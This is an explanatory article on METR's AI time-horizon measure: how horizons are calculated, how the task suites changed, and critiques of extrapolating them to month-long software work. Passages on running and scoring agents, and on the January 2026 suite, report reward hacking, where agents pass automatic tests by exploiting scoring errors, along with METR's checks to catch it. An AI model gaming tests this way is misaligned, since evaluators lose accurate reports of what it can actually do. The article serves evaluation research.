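# Extrapolating AI task-completion horizons to forecast the automation of software work

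## What is a time horizon, and what does the forecast claim?

A task-completion time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. A system with a time horizon of one hour has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. METR and others have since extrapolated this trend to forecast when AI systems could complete software projects that take a person a month.

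METR computes horizons from a fixed suite of tasks, which it has replaced twice. The original suite (TH1) dates from March 2025 and an enlarged version (TH1.1) from January 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current suite (TH2) on 20 November 2026. TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

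### Why test scores do not extend into the future

Developers usually describe a model's ability by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A percentage score has a ceiling, and models have been reaching it faster and faster. Once the best models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer show the upper limit of their ability. Researchers then write a harder test, whose percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves forecasters with no single quantity to draw a long trend line through, and that nobody can predict the scores of future models on tests that do not exist yet.

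Benchmark scores from 2025 show the difficulty. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that in roughly the first ten months of the year, the best models went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields. Over about the same period, they went from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A gain of 20 points on one test and 10 on the other can't be converted into a rate of progress, and GPQA Diamond had only about 15 points left to gain.

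*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, points out that people who build benchmarks often pick questions because current models fail them. This also biases any comparison between models and people.

### Measuring a model in human time

Kwa and colleagues proposed replacing the percentage with a duration. They collected 170 tasks that take people from about a second to about 30 hours, and had models attempt them. Models succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer, and a fit against the logarithm of human time explained roughly 80% of the variation in success. So one can fit a curve of success against task length for each model and find the length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

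Time horizons allow models of very different ability to be compared in a common unit. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Kwa and colleagues put its horizon at two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. A suite of timed tasks can still saturate, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as "nearly saturated", but longer tasks can be added without changing the unit.

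**Human time** is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete a task, and it serves as the task's length. To measure it, METR pays **baseliners** to attempt the tasks while being timed. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. An **agent** is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a terminal and a code editor, so that it can act over many steps. The **success threshold** is the success rate at which the horizon is measured. It is 50% unless stated otherwise, though METR also publishes horizons at 80%. The **doubling time** is the calendar time in which the horizon of the best models doubles along the fitted trend.

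"Task" also has a restricted meaning. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines it as a coherent unit of work that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a thousand separate one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system is a typical long task, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

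The examples below illustrate the scale. The first five come from Kwa and colleagues. The last is a task from METR's collection that Marcus singles out in *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique of the measure.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation |
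| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from example files |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming at a thirtyfold speed-up |
| 23 hours 37 minutes | Write payment-processing code that matches transactions across time zones and currencies without duplicates |

According to the paper, the shortest tasks that could be economically relevant projects on their own take about an hour, and eight-hour tasks amount to valuable pieces of software.

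The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate can differ widely from one task to another, even among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon is therefore of little use for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular two-hour task.

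### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to 12 hours of a person's work, though it is commonly misread as the time an agent works by itself. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent could finish a task that counts as long in twenty minutes, or run for days and still have a short horizon.

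The 12-hour figure covers only the kind of work in the suite, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It doesn't mean, as people also assume, that the agent can do whatever a person does in 12 hours. Horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes partly to poor perception.

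Even within software, the person whose time is measured is a newcomer. Baseliners start without prior context and get the same instructions as the agent, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a "12-hour" task would take an insider between about 40 minutes and two and a half hours, far less than the day and a half of an experienced engineer's output that a casual reader is likely to assume.

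### From "t-AGI" to METR's chart

The idea of ranking AI systems by task length predates METR's data. Kwa and colleagues credit it to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed grading artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, by a length of time. A "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours for the same task. Ngo argued that such a system would necessarily exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues also find similar concepts in two 2020 reports, Joseph Carlsmith's on the computing power needed to match the human brain and Ajeya Cotra's draft on AI timelines.

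METR made the idea measurable, using more than 800 timed human attempts that totaled 2,529 hours of work, but it also used a less demanding test. Ngo's test compares an AI with experts across a wide range of work, while METR's requires an agent to reach a fixed standard on about half of a set of software and research tasks. An agent could therefore pass METR's test without passing Ngo's, and Kwa and colleagues say explicitly that they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. Much of the commentary ignored this distinction. Second Thoughts complained that readers had widely taken the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

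### The forecast and its premises

The paper claims that if its results carry over to real software work, extending the trend predicts that within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A month here means a **work-month**, or about 167 working hours. The authors chose that length partly because of Ngo's argument. They also reasoned that new employees start producing value for their employer after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as an employee does.

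The extrapolation is simple. If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, the wait until it reaches a target *H* is

*D* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀).

OpenAI's o3, the most capable model in the paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A work-month is 91 times as long, which is six and a half doublings. At the paper's doubling time of about seven months, those doublings would take a little under four years.

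This calculation now matters to forecasters, policymakers and investors. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes starting from the measured doubling time to set her prediction for the end of 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cited the growth of horizons in an update to the International AI Safety Report, which they write for policymakers. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, at a time when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips.

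Extrapolating from the chart to month-long projects requires assuming that the measurement is sound, the trend will continue, the success rate is high enough to be useful, and benchmark tasks represent real work.

An error that affects all the horizons equally does limited damage to the forecast, because the formula takes a logarithm. If every figure were ten times too high, the forecast would slip by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at seven months each. An error in the slope is worse, since it multiplies the whole wait. This is why METR defends the long-run growth rate while conceding that the horizon of any single model is imprecise. But the slope depends on whether human time is a good measure of a task's difficulty for AI, and Marcus thinks it is not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds a more specific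 problem. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas beyond half an hour difficulty climbs steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The chart shows both as the same tenfold step, so a trend line fitted across them combines doublings of unequal difficulty.

Whether the trend continues depends on its causes, which the chart doesn't show. Kwa and colleagues note that training agents to act over many steps could steepen the trend, as could AI systems that take over AI research, while limits on the growth of computing power could flatten it. The error bars on their forecast date don't account for any of these possibilities.

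The forecast also depends on the success rate required. An agent that fails half the time may be well worth using where failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. In the original paper, horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter than at 50% but grew at almost the same pace, so moving to the stricter threshold delayed the forecast by a bit over a year. When the best systems had horizons of about an hour, many far shorter real tasks had still not been automated, and *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives unreliability as one of the reasons.

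Critics attack the last premise hardest, and with reason, because if it fails there may be no fixed number of doublings that makes up the difference. The tasks in the original suite are scored automatically, involve no coordination with other people or agents, and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, concludes that the chart provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far if it means that performance on such tasks is no evidence at all, but the tasks do differ from real work, as METR acknowledges. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that agents at work manage far shorter tasks than extrapolations of the chart imply, and that the discrepancy is widening. METR's own November update points to a similar weakness in work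 that calls for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then graded, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful.

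## How is a horizon calculated from task results?

To calculate a horizon, METR needs to know how long a skilled person takes on each task and how often a given agent succeeds at it. Fitting a success curve to these pairs of numbers is quick. Most of the work is writing the tasks, timing people on them and checking what the agents did.

### The original tasks

No single collection of tasks ran from one second to 30 hours, so Kwa and colleagues built TH1 from three.

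**SWAA** (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 tasks, each a single step in a software developer's work that takes 1 to 30 seconds. A typical task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Kwa and colleagues wrote these tasks for the study so that they could measure models from before 2023. Without them, the shortest task in the suite would take a minute, thirty times GPT-2's horizon of two seconds.

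**HCAST** (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. A task of around ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package. The data-conversion script and the trading-strategy tool described earlier are examples of one-hour and eight-hour tasks, respectively.

**RE-Bench** (Research Engineering Benchmark) supplied seven difficult tasks in machine-learning research engineering. Solutions earn a score on a continuous scale, so METR fixes the human time at eight hours for all seven tasks and looks at what score people reach in that time.

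The tasks are self-contained and state clearly what counts as success, so that a program can score them. The collections contain no tasks between 30 seconds and one minute long, and Kwa and colleagues found a jump in models' success rates between SWAA and HCAST that a smooth curve can't fit.

### Timing the people

METR hires baseliners as contractors. Most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. Those who work on software tasks have more experience than those who work on machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Baseliners generally have the same tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

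The original study used 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded, and 249 at SWAA tasks, of which 236 succeeded. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. SWAA attempts last only seconds, so nearly all of that time went into the HCAST and RE-Bench attempts, which averaged about four and a half hours each.

For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of their *n* completion times. Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours. The slowest time raises the ordinary average to 3 hours 40 minutes, while the geometric mean is about two and a half hours. The geometric mean also suits the success curve, which uses the logarithm of human time, because taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms.

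This average excludes failed attempts, which made up nearly half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If most people who try a task fail, its recorded length comes from the few who succeeded, and they may well be faster than the rest.

Some tasks have no usable timings. Kwa and colleagues had human attempts for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for another 21, all in HCAST. (These add up to 169, but the paper elsewhere gives the total as 170.) METR has also used completion times from quality-assurance tests, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions.

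The calculation treats each human time as exact, whatever its source. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that this ignores how few attempts many of the times are based on. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that noise in the human times probably inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models, though by a very uncertain amount.

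### Running and scoring the agents

A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Scaffolds range from ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, to commercial coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Because the choice of scaffold can affect the results, METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, picks a scaffold that suits the model and makes adjustments to remove spurious failures. It then runs the model with that scaffold on a separate, larger test set.

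An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so METR runs each agent on each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR later used six, or roughly a thousand runs per model. Each run has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

METR then reduces every run to a success or a failure. Many tasks, including everything in SWAA, have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the baseliner was also trying to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A run that falls short of the threshold counts as a failure, however close it comes.

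An agent can sometimes pass the automatic tests without doing the work, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens. It says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model. It doesn't evaluate every notable release, and it warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

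### The success curve

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%. With *t* for a task's human time and *h* for the agent's 50% horizon, the equation is

log-odds of success = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at a 50% success rate, positive above it and negative below it.

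When a task's human time equals the horizon, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Each doubling of the human time subtracts *β* from the log-odds. An agent with a large *β* goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure over a few doublings, while one with a small *β* declines gradually and will fail some short tasks and solve some very long ones. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and *β* for each agent separately. (Using a different base for the logarithm of time would rescale *β* and leave *h* unchanged.)

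Kwa and colleagues adapted this method from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyze exams. Psychologists infer a question's difficulty from which people answer it correctly. METR instead uses the time a task takes people as its difficulty, so it can express an agent's ability in hours. The drawback is that a task that is slow for people but trivial for a model still counts as hard.

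A single scale of difficulty makes sense only if different models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that they do, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. The scale also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian relaxes this assumption by fitting a more flexible curve.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks at each of four lengths, once each, with the following invented results.

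| Human time | log₂ of hours | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Log-odds | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 19 | 95% | 2.94 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 15 | 75% | 1.10 | 78% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 9 | 45% | −0.20 | 41% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 10% | −2.20 | 12% |

The success rate falls past 50% between one and four hours. One can estimate the crossing point by hand by plotting the log-odds of success against log₂ of the human time in hours and drawing the best straight line through the four points. The line falls by about 0.84 per doubling of human time and reaches zero, which corresponds to 50% success, at 1.49 on the horizontal axis. This rough method gives a horizon of 2^1.49, or about 2.8 hours.

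The rough method fails if an agent solves all the tasks at some length, because the log-odds there would be infinite. Logistic regression avoids this by using the individual successes and failures. It finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed pattern of 45 successes and 35 failures most probable. Here, *h* = 2.9 hours and *β* = 0.81, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 2.25.

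The fitted curve also predicts success rates for untested task lengths. This agent should solve about 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its horizon at an 80% success rate would be about 53 minutes.

METR's own fits include regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. METR found a mistake in this part of the calculation and corrected its published horizons on 3 March 2026.

### Weights and error bars

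The example counts every task equally, but many of METR's tasks are closely related, and METR groups these into families. An agent that can solve one task in a family has a good chance of solving the others, so a large family could dominate the result if all its tasks counted in full.

Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task alone in its family has a weight of 1. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of one third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks. Large families still count more than small ones, but less than in proportion to their size.

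Kwa and colleagues calculate the error bars with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They draw task families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then draw tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. They fit the curve again to this sample and record the horizon. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons is the confidence interval.

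This interval mainly reflects the choice of tasks. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a sample that happens to contain easy ones raises the estimate for all models at once. METR therefore trusts the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. The resampling does not vary the human times, so errors in those times do not widen the interval.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

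### The enlarged suite of January 2026

TH1.1 used the same method as the original study but changed many of the tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST that were not in the original study but later passed METR's quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, changing the task, the estimate of how long it takes a human, or both. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to reward-hack. By METR's counts, 102 of the original 170 tasks stayed the same.

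| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models evaluated | 33 | 14 |
| Evaluation software | Vivaria | Inspect |

The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. With TH1.1, the upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But while the number of long tasks more than doubled to 31, the number with measured human times fell by one to five, and the other 26 rely on estimates. The top of the scale, where the best models now are, therefore depends largely on judgments of how long a person would need, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

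METR also replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it had developed in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the switch affected results, it ran five models on the original tasks with both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which suggests that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the new suite, METR compared three models and found that each had almost the same horizon with either software. The horizon for o3 was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR concluded that the software accounted for only a small share of the changes in its estimates, and that most came from the new tasks and random variation between runs.

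METR had no rigid rule for which tasks belonged in the suite, and it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. If so, horizons from the two suites measure slightly different quantities. METR's long-run trend line also mixes the suites. It still uses TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because re-running them on TH1.1 would have required significant changes to the scaffold.

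### Longer tasks in TH2

TH1.1 soon had too few difficult tasks. METR explained in February 2026 that the tasks driving the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. It posted a notice in May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

To locate the 50% point on the success curve, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. A stronger agent in the worked example might have success rates of 99%, 97%, 92% and 80% at the same four lengths. Its success rate never drops to 50%, so the fit has to extend the curve beyond the data, and it gives a horizon of about 100 hours. With 20 tasks at the 16-hour length, solving one more would raise the success rate there from 80% to 85% and the estimated horizon to about 220 hours.

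TH2's longer tasks extend the range, though Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimated. In their appendix on human times, Kinniment and colleagues cover both baselining and difficulty estimation, continuing the shift toward estimates that began with TH1.1.

Timing people on three successful attempts at a single work-month task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human time in the original study. If half of the attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, that time could double. Asking experts to estimate task lengths takes far less time, but the horizon then depends on how well they can guess the length of work that nobody has timed.

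TH2's more open-ended tasks are also harder to score. The original procedure requires a target that a program can check, and work such as designing a new AI evaluation has no such target.

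## How much does the number depend on the tasks, the timings and the fitted curve?

A different choice of tasks, human completion times or success curve can change a single model's horizon by a third, and a few such choices together can halve it. The growth rate is much steadier, because only errors that affect strong and weak models unequally change it.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the usual test case. Its 12-hour horizon was the longest on METR's chart when METR checked its own method in March 2026, and it was close to the upper end of the task lengths in the TH1.1 suite, where the data constrain an estimate least.

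### The human times

Witkin thinks the way METR obtained its human completion times may compromise the whole benchmark. For HCAST, METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each attempted about four tasks. Witkin calculates that the original study had only about three successful attempts per task. He argues that so few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general.

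He also finds it bizarre that METR paid baseliners by the hour, since slow workers earned more. Bonuses partly offset this. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the baseliners' average time, and the fastest person also received their full rate times that average. At $100 an hour, on a task that takes people four hours on average, the fastest baseliner might finish in three hours and collect $900, while someone who took six would collect $800. But a baseliner with no chance of finishing first still earned $100 more for each extra hour.

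In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared different people's times on the same tasks to estimate how much the small number of attempts matters. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. If METR's model of this noise is right, 80% of averages over three attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8. Estimates by researchers and experts are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. In their reanalysis of TH1.1, Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks have no valid timings and use an expert's estimate instead.

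More baseliners would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't fix a biased selection. If METR's contacts are faster than most engineers, the measured task times are too short, and if hourly pay encourages dawdling, they are too long. The choice of reference group could matter even more. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. None of these differences affects the growth rate as long as it changes the times for short and long tasks by the same factor.

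Noise in the human times can also bias the results at the upper end of the scale. Some tasks are among the longest only because the person METR timed was slow or an expert guessed too high. As a group, the longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their recorded times, so an agent that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate this bias, METR added more noise to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

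By the same method, METR found no substantial effect on models older than Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting for this bias would lower the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by about two-thirds of a doubling, which would make the recent trend less steep. The bias could therefore distort the measured growth rate, at least over short periods.

ErnestScribbler reanalysed the whole trend on 29 November 2026, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast by about eight months at the original paper's doubling time of seven months.

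ErnestScribbler also included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out of its averages. A person who gives up after ten hours would have needed longer to finish, so including these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is enough to offset much of the reduction that METR estimated for noise.

Stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, which might bias the measured growth rate, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but unusually fast people worked on the "16-hour" tasks, which would take a typical baseliner 32 hours. Models that seem to have progressed from one hour to 16, or four doublings, have really gone through five, so the true doubling time is a fifth shorter than the measured one. If the length of the longest tasks were overestimated instead, the true doubling time would be longer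 than the measured one.

### The success curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a small choice in its analysis that had tilted the trend. Its original fits included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the horizon. It tended to lower the horizons of weak models. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, and changed early ones less.

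Failing easy tasks can raise an agent's estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial. A steep curve fits even a few such failures poorly, so the fitted curve is shallower and its 50% point moves to longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

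In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR had already acknowledged that its curve was too rigid and that some kind of spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, would be better. It had kept the two-parameter curve partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand.

For the March note, METR tried about ten alternative methods, including S-curves with other shapes, a 99.5% ceiling on reliability, a single steepness for all models, and a simple rolling average of success rates. The resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5, and reasonable alternatives gave horizons up to 35% below the published value. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The logistic curve with a single steepness did best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each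 model.

The table collects several of METR's calculations for Opus 4.6. The private tasks are those that METR has not made public.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published value after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise, single steepness for all models | 7 h 51 min |
| Adjusted for noise, METR's usual curve | 7 h 38 min |
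| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these alternative values are lower than the published estimate, though they lie within its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. On METR's checks alone, 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. The main reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that METR has not yet tried to account for the failed human attempts.

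The LessWrong user shash42 suspected in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the fitted curve itself could be producing the exponential trend. Using only each model's overall accuracy and assuming a constant steepness, shash42 recovered much the same straight line on the logarithmic chart. This shows that a horizon is largely a model's overall score converted into hours. The conversion doesn't explain the steady growth, though. Release dates play no part in fitting the success curves, so if scores had stalled for a year, horizons would have stalled too.

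A METR employee, replying to the post in a personal capacity, said that many different curves give the same exponential trend, including a deliberately crude straight-line fit. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81 used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer, and still found a doubling time of roughly four months. These results describe past growth, and forecasts can still differ. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves that match the TH1.1 data equally well but diverge when extrapolated.

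### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian built two models that drop METR's assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. The first converts human time into difficulty with a single spline for all the AI systems. The second, an item-response model, also estimates each task's difficulty based on which systems solved it, and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family. To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both models predicted better than a standard logistic fit on all 12 measures, although for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

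The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An exam can have a similar flat stretch. Suppose a teacher orders ten questions by how long they take students, and questions 4 to 7 are equally hard. A student who improves slightly may go from being stuck at question 4 to solving question 7, which looks like a large advance if judged only by question number.

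When AI systems were passing through the flat stretch, a system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whether the task took 15 seconds or 16 hours. This is why the tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 required much less improvement in ability than the next tenfold gain, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This mostly changes the estimates for older systems. The largest revisions are to six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The three methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

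### How a few tasks can decide the result

METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does, often a factor of two in either direction. No task in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, but Opus 4.6's confidence interval extends to 66 hours, more than twice that.

This makes recent changes in the trend hard to interpret. METR's David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The jump could mean that progress had sped up, or it could be a statistical artifact.

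Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite was saturated only at the 50% threshold. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's chart in May 2026, he saw plenty of room left at 80% success and more at 95%. He is right about 80%, where Naam's version of the chart gives Mythos a horizon of about four hours, well within the range of the tasks. But that doesn't help to locate the 50% point, where most forecasts start. Saturation also isn't the only obstacle to measurement now. Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks in November 2026, but their title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

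In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 made a similar complaint about the middle of the scale. The best models' horizons rose from about one hour to four during 2025, but the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of those between two and four hours. By shash42's account, there were just six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training its models in cybersecurity.

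Running an agent several times on each task does not make up for having few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Later runs on a task therefore add little information, and a model's thousand or so runs provide less evidence about its horizon than the same number of independent runs would.

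The 14 tasks also make the measure easy to game, according to shash42, because METR has published descriptions of what HCAST tasks involve. A developer could train a model on similar problems, and might do so without thinking of METR, since companies want to improve their models at machine learning and cybersecurity anyway. One commenter replied that the conclusion of exponential progress rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets, not just on these tasks. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend but a weaker one of the recent growth rate, because if companies increasingly train models on work that resembles METR's tasks, horizons will rise faster than ability on other software work.

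Models may also have seen the tasks. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study to their published contamination ratings. Eleven of those families had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks without solutions. By METR's count, 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were public along with their solutions. Leaving out those 34 usually changed a model's horizon by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%.

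The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimization problem. If so, its score is legitimate, but a handful of tasks still accounts for nearly five hours of its 12-hour time horizon.

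METR (2026) noted when announcing TH1.1 that the growth trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The mix of tasks can therefore affect the growth rate as well as individual horizons, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing growth rates across suites.

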